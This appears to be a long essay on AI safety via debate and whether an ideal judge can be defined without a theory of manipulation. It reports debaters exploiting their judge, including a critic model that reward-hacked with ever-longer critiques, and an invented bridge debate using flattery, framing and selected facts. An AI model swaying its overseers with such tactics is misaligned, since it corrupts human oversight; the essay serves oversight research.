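# Separating legitimate argument from manipulation when defining the judge in AI debate

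## How AI debate depends on its judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the winner. Training then makes the systems more likely to argue in ways that win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is the best-known scheme for scalable oversight, which means getting useful feedback on a system from a supervisor who knows less than the system does.

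### The game and the hope behind it

People can train an AI system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot do it themselves, by judging which attempts look good. Neither method helps when people cannot tell a bad answer from a good one. Irving and colleagues therefore add a second system that points out flaws in the first system's answer. The first system may then point out flaws in those objections, and so on, until the dispute is simple enough for a person to settle.

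Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins and which loses. A single model can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, which is how the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, nobody has to run the debate, because the opening answer is what the user wanted.

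The original example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge has heard only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, and knows nothing about the beaches, for example. That line is still evidence about the whole tree if each debater chose the strongest move available. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching who wins, without understanding the moves.

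AI debate rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Its inventors call this claim central and treat it as a question for experiment. If the claim holds, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) hypothesize that optimal play, which they define as giving the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. An argument can be convincing without being true, so this result depends on the judge finding true arguments the most convincing.

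### What winning teaches the debaters

Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for a human judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." But the debaters are trained only on the judge's verdict. If a judge tries to follow the instruction and still tends to pick whichever side sounds more confident, training produces debaters that sound confident.

The 2018 paper's only machine experiment shows this on a small scale. The judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to rival digits, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, while the true digit won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. Although it could reveal only real pixels, the dishonest debater still found the judge's weak spot.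 Its successful lies clustered on eights and nines, whereas errors on random pixels were scattered, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The likely cause was a rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 should have had a stroke.

Language models also learn to exploit the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a weaker model with fixed weights acted as judge. In early runs the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it was winning on almost every problem. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer stopped this. Debate with the cap kept the judge's verdicts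 accurate for much longer than training without a critic, so the results are on balance good news for the method. The researchers still think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless someone restricts the debaters.

The problem was visible because the mathematical questions had answers known independently of the debate. Without those answers, observers could not tell a critic that wins nearly every time from one that is nearly always right.

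Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formalize this dependence. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play can only end in answers with zero deviation from the truth. The judge is not a player in their model, and they suggest treating it as a parameter, J, that determines what the debaters may say, when the debate stops, which fact is checked and what payoffs the debaters receive. Changing J changes the game and its best moves, so any guarantee that debate produces truth applies to a particular J. The first theorem about debate showed how much a judge with limited computing power could decide with debate's help, but it assumed that the judge makes no errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes "good human input" among the conditions its case depends on.

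### Doing without a definition of good argument

Irving and colleagues, who proposed AI debate, recognized that training a system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. They reply in part that debate differs from a courtroom, where one advocate may have to argue the wrong side. In AI debate both systems choose what to defend, so neither has the job of fooling the human. They count this as an advantage, partly because "we do not know what that means a priori". They hope that being convincing will come to mean revealing subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship".

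They do not spell out one consequence of this admission. Designers who cannot say in advance what counts as fooling the human also cannot say in advance that a reward for convincing the human will not reward fooling. The same problem arises when they consider rewarding both debaters for honesty. They reject the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two systems could collude on lies that sound consistent.

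Debate therefore relies on the opponent, rather than a definition, to separate legitimate argument from manipulation. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, expresses hope that this can work even without "an a priori mechanism for distinguishing good arguments from bad". If one debater misleads, the other has a strong incentive to expose it, and the judge can be instructed to penalize whatever is exposed. This assumes that the judge will recognize a misleading move once someone points it out, and will then stop being swayed by it. The paper itself raises the concern that people may believe what they want to hear.

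Irving and Askell picture debate as amplifying a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when shown the bias can still produce unbiased debates, and honest debaters can help a judge who is able to check facts but doesn't know where to look. If a judge likes having a prejudice confirmed, the debaters' best strategy is to confirm it, and the debates come out more prejudiced than the judge was alone. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Irving and Askell say that this threshold is only an intuition, that the region between success and failure could be very large, and that the threshold might differ from question to question. The last possibility matters most here because the same person could then judge an engineering measurement well and a threat to their own family badly.

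### An illustration: the bridge

The following case is invented, as an illustration. A city must decide whether to close an old road bridge. One debater argues for closing it and the other for keeping it open during repairs. The judge is a resident with no training in engineering. Over its turns, the debater for closure

- (a) cites an inspector's measurement: a crack in a main girder has grown from 12 to 19 millimetres in a year;
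- (b) adds a photograph of a bridge that collapsed in another country;
- (c) notes, truly, that the judge's daughter crosses the bridge every day;
- (d) lists thirty facts about the bridge, all of them true and all of them picked because they favour closure;
- (e) tells the judge that few lay people grasp structural risk so quickly;
- (f) states the risk as a 3% chance of failure within ten years, where a 97% chance of standing would have sounded mild.

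The judge votes for closure. Even if closure is the right answer, the verdict applies to the whole exchange, so all six moves are rewarded together. Training on many such wins therefore reinforces the compliment along with the measurement.

Legitimate argument influences a verdict through considerations that bear on the question, given the weight they deserve. Manipulation is influence on a verdict that is neither legitimate argument nor force or threat. The crack measurement is clearly legitimate argument, and the flattery is manipulation because it has nothing to do with bridges. The other four moves are open to dispute, and philosophers' rival accounts of manipulation would classify them differently.

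Nothing in the list is false, except perhaps the compliment. The central claim of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but here the opponent has almost no lie to refute. It has to persuade the judge that true statements are having an effect they should not have, which requires the judge to have some view of what effect they should have.

### Three judges

Discussions of debate use the word "judge" for at least three different things, and much depends on which one a given claim concerns.

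The actual judge is the person or model that judges the debate, including faults such as tiredness, a liking for praise and attachment to family. Some faults cause random errors, which cancel out when the judgment is repeated or averaged over several judges. Others cause systematic errors, which the judge makes reliably on some kind of question and which averaging doesn't remove. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic errors as a weak point of debate.

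The instructed judge is the same person or model after selection, training and guidance. Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes, giving more weight to people who prove to be better judges, and teaching people to judge. Irving and Askell go further and hope for "superjudges", similar to the amateur forecasters who predicted world events better than many professionals and improved with practice.

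OpenAI tested debate in late 2019 with human debaters arguing over tricky physics problems. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the guidance they settled on for judges. Judges should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, accept whatever both debaters agree on, and rule against anyone caught lying or misleading. The assumption may be false in a given debate, but that does little harm to the incentives, because if an honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is still the best strategy. The guidance also makes judging easier, since judges can look for a lie instead of weighing two whole cases.

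In the team's earlier free-form debates, very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate still could not reliably find the right answer. Often the dishonest debater had broken the problem down wrongly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong conclusion. This is close to move (d). A judge who accepts whatever both sides agree on will accept all thirty facts about the bridge. Under the guidance, the judge should punish misleading behaviour but has to decide what counts as misleading.

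The idealized judge is a hypothetical judge who lacks some or all of the actual judge's faults and whose verdict serves as the standard. Irving and Askell need such a judge to define a right answer when people cannot supply one. They ask the reader to imagine a person who has all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps avoid them. The right answer is the one the person would give in that state, which Irving and Askell call reflective equilibrium, after the term in philosophy. They doubt that the idea is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments do not come from a rational core with errors layered on top. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) draws a similar line between training on a supervisor's immediate, superficial volition and training on her extrapolated volition, which is roughly what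 she would want if she knew more and thought longer.

The idealized judge is not available in practice. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments with human judges, calls the difference between what people want and what their ideal selves would want the "idealization gap". He says that researchers have no idea how to bridge it. An ideal can still be useful as a target for training and rules if someone can define it.

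The definition by reflection handles two parts of the bridge example well. A judge who knows everything also knows the facts on the other side, so thirty selected ones would no longer sway them. A judge with time to think notices that a 3% chance of failing and a 97% chance of standing describe the same risk. The judge's daughter is a harder case. A parent's extra concern may be a bias that reflection should remove from a decision about a whole city. It may equally be something the judge rightly cares about, in which case removing it would produce a different person rather than a better version of the judge. More facts and more time do not obviously settle which it is. The definition also includes a helper who points out biases "in a way that helps", but pointing out biases is itself a way of influencing the judge.

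### Value specification and the question it raises

Value specification is the problem of defining what humans want, explicitly or by other means, well enough to aim an AI system at it. Few researchers now expect to write human values down as rules. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes the dominant approaches as attempts to specify, extract or learn a representation of human values and then optimize a system towards it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the difficulty into a normative problem (what the target should be), an epistemic one (what people actually want and what the consequences of actions will be) and a dynamic one (the target changes over time).

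AI debate was designed to let AI systems learn goals too complex to write down, by asking people to judge, with assistance. Irving and Askell list a satisfactory definition of human values as the first subproblem of alignment. They also remark that any alignment scheme is itself a proposed definition of what being aligned means, and in debate that definition depends on the judge.

It is unclear whether anyone can define the idealized judge without a normative theory of rational influence, an account of which ways of changing a mind are proper rather than which ones work. Michael thinks that helping people better understand what they want will require "normative hypotheses" about what constitutes manipulation and what constitutes edification. Alternatively, a procedure that provides more time, more knowledge or a capable opponent might be enough to identify the right judge without such a theory.

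If separating legitimate argument from manipulation requires a theory, writing that theory might itself mean specifying human values. That would be awkward for debate, because its designers would have to settle part of what people value in order to build the judge who was supposed to reveal it. It might also be a much smaller job than specifying values in full. Michael expects that people who want very different things can still agree on reasonable general norms for truthfulness. A rule that flattery should not count towards a verdict looks like such a norm, because people who disagree about bridges could all accept it, but a rule about how much a parent may weigh a daughter's safety against a city's traffic does not.

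## What philosophers say manipulation is

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. The main survey is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* by Robert Noggle (2018, substantially revised in March 2026). Noggle, who also defends one of the competing accounts, begins with a man who has failed to change a woman's mind with reasons and will not use force. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, yet it is hard to say what nagging and exaggerating have in common.

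Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* defines the term before judging it, because a manipulative act can be good. For example, a doctor might manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk.

The most important feature of a definition of manipulation for AI debate is what someone must know to apply it. If the definition depends on what the judge ought to believe, feel or attend to, designers need a theory of proper influence to screen out manipulation. They could do without one if researchers could apply the definition by observing only the judge, including what the judge notices, which words change the vote and whether the vote is the same the next day.

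### Influence that bypasses reason

One natural view is that a manipulator bypasses the target's reasoning instead of engaging it. The clearest cases are imaginary, such as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that makes people buy a drink without thinking. A psychologist could identify this kind of manipulation by checking whether deliberation played any part in the decision, without judging what the person should have decided.

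Hardly anything qualifies, though. None of the tactics in Noggle's example shuts out the woman's deliberation entirely. Neither does any of the six moves in the bridge example, where the judge reads the compliment and thinks about the photograph.

Some manipulation even depends on the target's reasoning. In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin describes a medical researcher who needs terminally ill volunteers. The researcher truthfully tells them that a new drug often has serious side effects and that, in an earlier study, it extended life by twice as much as the standard drug. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. The volunteers weigh the side effects against the doubling, as he hoped, and may accept a trade they would have refused if they had known the absolute numbers.

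Broadening the definition to cover every influence other than giving reasons catches more manipulation, but it also includes too much. It would count showing graphic pictures of the harm from smoking, asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, and dressing up for a job interview. A defender could reply that some emotional appeals are rational. As Noggle notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the defender then has to say which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer. The definition would need a standard for which feelings are reasonable, as well as a psychological test.

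### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a paper on online manipulation, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition suits the 3% framing, because few judges would notice that the wording had influenced them. It also covers misdirection and many kinds of deception.

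Of the accounts that cover everyday manipulation, this one comes closest to being applicable with psychology alone. Experimenters could show judges different wordings of the same debate, see which wordings change votes, and ask the judges what moved them. If a wording changes votes and no judge mentions it, the influence was probably hidden, regardless of which vote is correct.

The usual objection is that much manipulation happens in the open. A teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is going on. Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of them a recovering alcoholic. The other tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of drunkenness. She relapses and loses the promotion. Some philosophers answer that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden,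 but the colleague in Gorin's example is open about that too.

The account also has an odd result in a debate. Once the opponent restates the percentage the other way round, or tells the judge that the photograph is there to frighten, the influence is no longer hidden and so no longer counts as manipulation, even if it works as well as before. Debate's inventors hope that exposing a misleading move will usually defeat it. That may be right for a percentage, but a photograph can still frighten the judge after the opponent has explained why it is there.

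Hidden influences can also be helpful. A clear diagram of the girder might help the judge understand the crack without the judge realizing that the diagram helped. Anyone who wants to allow the diagram but ban the framing must claim that the diagram improved the judge's view of the risk and the framing made it worse, which requires a standard for what that view should be.

### Trickery and mistakes

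Noggle's own proposal, from 1996, defines manipulation as trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the norms that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is focused on something less relevant to the choice. A common example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

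This handles the bridge example well. The compliment encourages confidence or goodwill that has nothing to do with the girder. The thirty selected facts keep the judge's attention on one side and probably leave the judge with a false belief about the balance of evidence. The 3% framing is manipulation if it leads the judge to give the risk more weight than a 3% risk deserves.

Observing the judge cannot establish how much attention a risk deserves. An eye tracker could show that the judge spent four minutes on the photograph and one on the inspector's figures, but whether four minutes is too long depends on how relevant the photograph is to this bridge.

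Defenders of the account disagree about whose standard determines what counts as a fault. Some, including Noggle in 1996, hold that manipulators try to induce what they themselves regard as a fault. Others hold that the belief or emotion must actually be faulty. To apply the first standard to an AI debater, designers would need to know what the debater regards as true, and they may have no reliable way to find out. The second standard requires knowing the facts, which in real use are what the debate was supposed to establish. Researchers can avoid this second problem in experiments by choosing questions with known answers.

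The trickery account also leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not create any false belief or misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle extended it into the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. A parent nagged into allowing a phone may still think it is a bad idea. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle leaves open whether manipulative pressure works this way. If it does, observers could detect that kind of manipulation by comparing what people do with what they themselves think best, without needing any other standard. This helps little in the bridge example, where the compliment and the framing would change what the judge thinks best.

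### Pressure

Other philosophers describe manipulation in terms of pressure. Faden, Beauchamp and King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor. On this view, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than anyone could reasonably resist. Most of these philosophers claim only that such pressure is one form of manipulation.

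Debaters can put little pressure on the judge, since they cannot punish the judge. The compliment might make it slightly awkward to vote the other way, and the remark about the judge's daughter could work as a guilt trip. An observer could measure how uncomfortable disagreeing would make the judge, but good evidence also makes disagreement uncomfortable. A judge who has seen the crack measurement may feel foolish voting to keep the bridge open. The observer has to know which discomfort has to do with the bridge in order to count the awkwardness as manipulation and the crack measurement as argument.

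### Influence that ignores reasons

Gorin offers a counterexample to each of the proposals that manipulation always involves deception, harm, lost autonomy or bypassed reason. He concludes that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. A sincere persuader who notices a hole in an argument will normally stop using it, even if the listener hasn't noticed the hole, whereas a manipulator will keep using the argument as long as it persuades the listener.

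His best example involves only good arguments. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends those months earning your trust with sound arguments, sensible advice and claims you can easily check. You are right to accept each of them, but if you later found the person's diary, you would rightly conclude that you had been a target of manipulation all along. Michael Klenk's 2022 account also concerns the manipulator's attitude. Klenk holds that a manipulator is negligent, choosing a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the target.

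An AI debater that learns only from verdicts picks every move for its effect. If that is what manipulation means, all six moves are manipulation, including the measurement. That may be a fair description of such a debater, but it doesn't help the judge tell the moves apart.

The idea is more useful when applied to single moves, by asking whether a move would have worked equally well if the facts had been different. If the crack had not grown, the opponent could produce the correct figure, and a sensible judge would drop the point. The compliment works just as well whether the bridge is sound or crumbling. Researchers could run this test by changing the facts and recording the judge's votes, but they would first have to decide which factual changes should change a vote.

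Noggle raises a related problem for all accounts of this kind. They have to specify which reasons manipulation fails to track, since there are moral reasons, prudential reasons, reasons as the target sees them and reasons as they really are. In debate, the judge has a set question, which partly solves the problem. Wanting to please a charming debater may be a reason for the judge to vote a certain way, but it is not a reason to think the bridge is unsafe. But the case of the daughter still depends on whether the judge is supposed to vote as a parent.

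### Combined accounts and doubts about any definition

Some manipulation looks like trickery and some like pressure, so several philosophers define it as either one or the other. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness of the target. An either-or definition fits the examples better but doesn't explain why they belong together. Rudinow's "weakness" also depends on a standard for what should influence the target, because enjoying praise is a weakness in a judge only if praise shouldn't affect the verdict.

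Others give up on a definition. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature on the usual list is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book treats manipulation as a cluster concept, built around the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. In his account, an influence is more manipulative the more it exploits psychological vulnerabilities, lacks transparency, has effects the target does not want, or departs from what people would expect in the situation, and there is no sharp boundary. Sunstein also doubts that a single definition will cover every case.

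Anne Barnhill's advice is the most practical for debate. She argues that, for many purposes, defining manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. Designers could follow this advice without using the word "manipulation", but they would need a list of features that spoil verdicts, which requires a view of what an unspoiled verdict looks like.

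### The accounts applied to the bridge

The table applies the main accounts to the six moves. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since no philosopher has written about this invented case, and several are open to argument. The last column assumes that training rewarded the debater only for winning.

| Move | Bypasses deliberation | Any non-rational influence | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Ignores reasons |
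|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Crack measurement | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| (b) Photograph of a collapse abroad | No | Yes | No | If the fear exceeds the danger | No | Yes |
| (c) The judge's daughter | No | Partly | No | If she gets more weight than she should | Slightly | Yes |
| (d) Thirty selected facts | No | No | Yes, until someone points out the selection | If the missing facts matter | No | Yes |
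| (e) Compliment | No | Yes | Only its purpose | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| (f) 3% framing | No | Yes | Yes, until someone restates it | If the risk gets too much weight | No | Yes |
| Does applying it take a standard for the judge? | No | Yes, to exempt harmless cases | Only to exempt helpful cases | Yes | Yes, to set aside the force of evidence | Yes, to say what counts as a reason |

The only account that never needs a standard allows all six moves. Treating every non-rational influence as manipulation distinguishes the measurement from the compliment, but it counts the photograph as manipulation however similar the two bridges are, and it allows the thirty facts. The hidden-influence account gives sensible answers about framing and selection but offers little guidance on fear.

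The trickery account gives the most believable verdicts, but most of them are conditional. To decide whether the conditions hold, someone needs a view about how dangerous the bridge is or how much the daughter should count.

### Fear that fits the danger

Banning emotional appeals is a poor way to avoid these judgments, because fear can be a correct response to the world. Someone who feels nothing on learning that a bridge may collapse under them has missed something about their situation. On Noggle's 1996 account, the fault lies only in emotions that don't suit the situation.

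McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, gives the example of a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with almost no narration. It states no premises and draws no conclusion. Viewers who come to think factory farming is wrong are responding to reasons, and McKenna thinks they do so no less rationally than people who read the same reasons set out as an argument. He separates the method of persuasion from the change of mind it produces, because a non-rational method can lead to a rational change.

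An emotion can have no connection to the reasons for the behaviour it produces. Gorin imagines a manipulator who makes someone sad only because that person tends to behave reasonably when sad. In other cases, he argues, a person needs the emotion to recognize the reasons. The fear raised by the photograph in the bridge debate could be of either kind. The photograph shows the judge what failure would mean here if the collapsed bridge had the same design and a similar crack, but not if an earthquake brought it down.

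Fear can also be too strong or too weak. A photograph of a collapsed bridge may make a 3% chance of collapse over ten years feel like a certainty, while a judge who reads only the number may not grasp that people would die. The right amount of fear lies somewhere between these, and measuring how afraid the judge is would not show what that amount is.

Sunstein lists two test cases that rely on fear. In one, a government requires frightening pictures of sick people on cigarette packets. In the other, a campaign advertisement sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music while an announcer reads accurate quotations out of context. A rule against appeals to fear would treat them alike, even though smoking does cause illness and an ugly photograph is no evidence about a candidate.

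A ban on emotion would also fail to stop distortion. McKenna points out that listeners can accept a plainly stated argument because it suits their politics. An emotional or value-laden framing can sometimes correct this. He takes up the legal scholar Dan Kahan's suggestion of presenting climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation. If this overcomes their resistance to considering the scientific evidence, and they then assess it fairly, McKenna counts the result as rational.

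Framing is often unavoidable, because the debater has to express the risk somehow, and even if both percentages appear, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) argue that deliberate framing is therefore harmless. Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded subway train are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle anyone to bump a rival off the train on the way to a job interview.

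### When every statement is a good reason

Two recent papers argue that rational persuasion is not always legitimate, and that people can sometimes justifiably complain about it even when a debater gives only true and relevant reasons.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position, and she thinks he would be mistaken to do so. She leaves them out to keep him from error. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

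1. A is trying to persuade B of some claim.
2. A believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. A knows something true that B might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. A deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead B.
5. B has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey thinks this usually wrongs Bob, who never agreed to hear a case that left out facts. Anna has also substituted her reasoning for his, and Bob may abandon his new belief when he learns the missing facts. Anna can defend herself if she only had time for her strongest points, but that defense is weaker in a long discussion.

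The fifth condition matters most for debate. Breakey exempts openly adversarial argument, where the audience can expect each side to hold things back, as jurors expect of lawyers. The thirty selected facts are not rational manipulation by that test, provided the judge understands that debaters leave things out. The exemption applies less clearly if designers tell the judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, as OpenAI's 2019 guidance did. The judge might then reasonably expect that debater to mention facts that weaken its case, and Breakey holds that rational manipulation is possible wherever expectations are unclear.

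Even a fully informed judge gets only limited help from knowing about the selection, because the judge learns that facts are missing but not which facts or how much they matter. Breakey's exemption removes Bob's grounds for complaint but doesn't improve his evidence.

*Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) starts from a strict definition of rational persuasion. One person rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude when they bring it about only by giving reasons for it, and the other person adopts it because they recognize some of those reasons. The persuader must intend all of this. The reasons must be facts that really count in favour of the attitude, and the persuader must state them explicitly. An anti-smoking film with subliminal flashes of damaged lungs would fail this test, even though the damage is a genuine reason to stop smoking.

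Mitchell and Douglas then list five features that can make influence wrong. It may interfere with a person's autonomy, induce a mistake, treat the person as less than an equal, cause harm, or come from someone with no standing to offer it. Rational persuasion, as they define it, can have any of these features. In their simplest case, Charles wants to know whether a shop is open, and Daphne has just seen that it is closed. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that today is a weekday, and that several regular customers have said nothing about a closure. All of this is true, and Charles reasonably concludes that the shop is open.

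For a debate judge, this is the most worrying case in either paper, because Charles has made no error of reasoning that training could correct. An opponent who had walked past the shop would correct him in one sentence. The bridge case is harder to correct, because Daphne's counterpart may omit many facts that are each minor, and the opponent has only a few short turns.

Their other cases are of less concern. In one, a politician speaking in a struggling neighbourhood talks about jobs and saves his support for gay rights for a different audience. Mitchell and Douglas object that he is choosing what will win votes instead of what his listeners care about most. Mitchell has argued separately that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead people even if every argument is rational. A debater does something similar if it mentions the daughter because this particular judge has one. In another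 case, Alice barely knows Bertha but presses excellent arguments on her, unasked, about whether to end a pregnancy. Alice may wrong Bertha by doing this, but that doesn't make her arguments weaker.

### Which standard a debate judge needs

Bertha's complaint differs in kind from Charles's. Charles ended up with a false belief, but Bertha may have grounds to object to how Alice treated her even if her belief is true. McKenna argues that an influence can meet an epistemic standard, which concerns what the evidence supports, and still fail a moral standard, which concerns how people may treat one another. He borrows the case of a father who bombards his daughter with good arguments for law school when she is considering graduate study in philosophy. She might be rational to accept them, but he has crowded out her own thinking about her life.

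The reverse also happens. Gorin describes a woman with dementia who has an infection and refuses to go to hospital. She often mistakes her son for her late husband, whose advice she would follow, so the son plays along and tells her to go. Many people would forgive him, even though her belief that her husband wants her to go is false.

A debate judge mainly needs the epistemic standard, because a verdict is useful only if it is right. Inducing a mistake is the most directly relevant of the five features in Mitchell and Douglas's list. A judge who also penalized debaters for lacking standing or showing disrespect could vote against the side with the better evidence.

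Moral standards still apply to the designers, who decide what debaters may do to the people judging them. The designers might forbid any mention of a judge's family because judges deserve privacy, even when the family is relevant. That rule would be about how judges are treated, and it could make their decisions somewhat less accurate.

Debate therefore needs a narrower theory, one that identifies which considerations bear on the question and roughly how much weight each deserves. The theory doesn't have to settle when deceiving a parent is kind or when advice is intrusive. For a factual question, the evidence mostly determines what is relevant and how much it matters, so a judge estimating how likely the bridge is to fail can ignore the daughter completely. Deciding whether to close the bridge also involves trade-offs that no measurement of the girder can settle.

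## Whether defining the ideal judge means specifying values

The argument that designers must settle some human values before they can define debate's judge has five steps and a conclusion:

1. Any guarantee that debate rewards right answers is a guarantee about debate before a particular judge.
2. Manipulation works on actual judges.
3. The guarantee must therefore concern an idealized judge.
4. An idealized judge is one who responds only to good reasons.
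5. On questions that involve values, people dispute what counts as a good reason and how much it weighs.
6. Defining the judge therefore means settling some of the values that debate was supposed to reveal.

The dependence on a particular judge is secure, as Kovařík and Carey's model makes clear.

Manipulation works in a debate only if it still sways the judge after the opponent replies. UK AISI's researchers take that possibility seriously in their safety case sketch, which outlines the argument a developer would need to make that a debate-trained system is safe. They are concerned about systematic error, for example from claims that play on biases or emotions. Experiments are needed to determine how often such claims beat a capable opponent.

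The weakest step in the argument is the one from manipulable judges to an idealized judge. The UK AISI sketch compares debate with a computation far too large to run, in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and a simulated human judges every line of dispute. For the sketch to work, debate must give roughly the same answers as this computation, and those answers must mostly be true. The second condition requires the simulated judges' systematic errors, measured against reality, to be small. Researchers can test real judges on questions with known answers and tolerate some error, so they don't have to describe a judge who responds only to good reasons.

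The ideal judge can be defined by accuracy when a question has a factual answer to check against. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which the ideal judge of what time it is is someone whose judgment tracks the time. The ideal judge of whether a girder will fail can be defined similarly. But there is no agreed standard for how much a parent may weigh a daughter's safety against a city's traffic, and even philosophers who believe in moral facts disagree about how to find them. The argument that defining the ideal judge means specifying values therefore applies fully only to questions whose answers depend partly on values.

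People do disagree about which reasons should count on those questions. Two residents could agree on every fact about the bridge and still disagree about whether being a parent should affect the vote. Defining the ideal judge therefore means specifying some values, but not all of them, since a designer who excludes flattery has not yet decided how to weigh safety against convenience. The remaining way to resist this conclusion is to define the judge without listing good reasons.

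### Judges defined by an audience or a procedure

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca tried this in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), a study of how people argue when proof is unavailable. They distinguished persuading a particular audience from convincing the "universal audience", meaning all reasonable people. An argument aimed at the universal audience cannot rely on what particular listeners love or fear. In the bridge example, the remark about the judge's daughter would have no effect on a listener without a daughter, while the crack measurement would convince almost anyone.

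But nobody can assemble the universal audience. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca accept that each speaker constructs it from their own knowledge of other people, and that every culture has its own version. A speaker can also defend a claim to universal agreement by calling anyone who disagrees unreasonable. An AI lab that trained a model to play the universal audience would have to decide whose disagreement counts, and that decision would largely determine the verdict on the question of the daughter.

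Jürgen Habermas focuses on the conditions of discussion. In his account of discourse, participants should yield only to the force of the better argument. Anyone able to speak may take part, introduce or question any claim, and express their own needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Designers could copy much of this by giving debaters equal turns and forbidding threats.

But the rules don't define the better argument. Habermas relies on participants who are trying to reach an understanding, and he contrasts them with people who act strategically, treating others as means to a result. AI debaters that learn from verdicts act strategically in this sense. Two of them could take equal turns, make no threats, and still spend every turn flattering the judge. So the procedure would need the judge that designers were trying to define, one who could recognize the better argument.

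### Endorsement after ideal reflection

A more promising definition counts an argument as good if the judge would still endorse its influence after ideal reflection. Irving and Askell define right answers in a similar way. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) considers a version of this definition for manipulation. Under it, an AI system counsels a person when it moves them towards what an idealized copy of them would conclude, given unlimited time and good circumstances, and manipulates them when it moves them away from that conclusion.

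This approach is attractive because each judge supplies the standard. Designers don't need to know whether parents should favour their daughters, only what this parent would think after reflecting. If reflection has a definite result, a question about values has an answer, and the only difficulty is the large amount of work needed to find it. Designers could then use debate to try to approximate that answer, just as they would for the infeasible computation in the UK AISI sketch.

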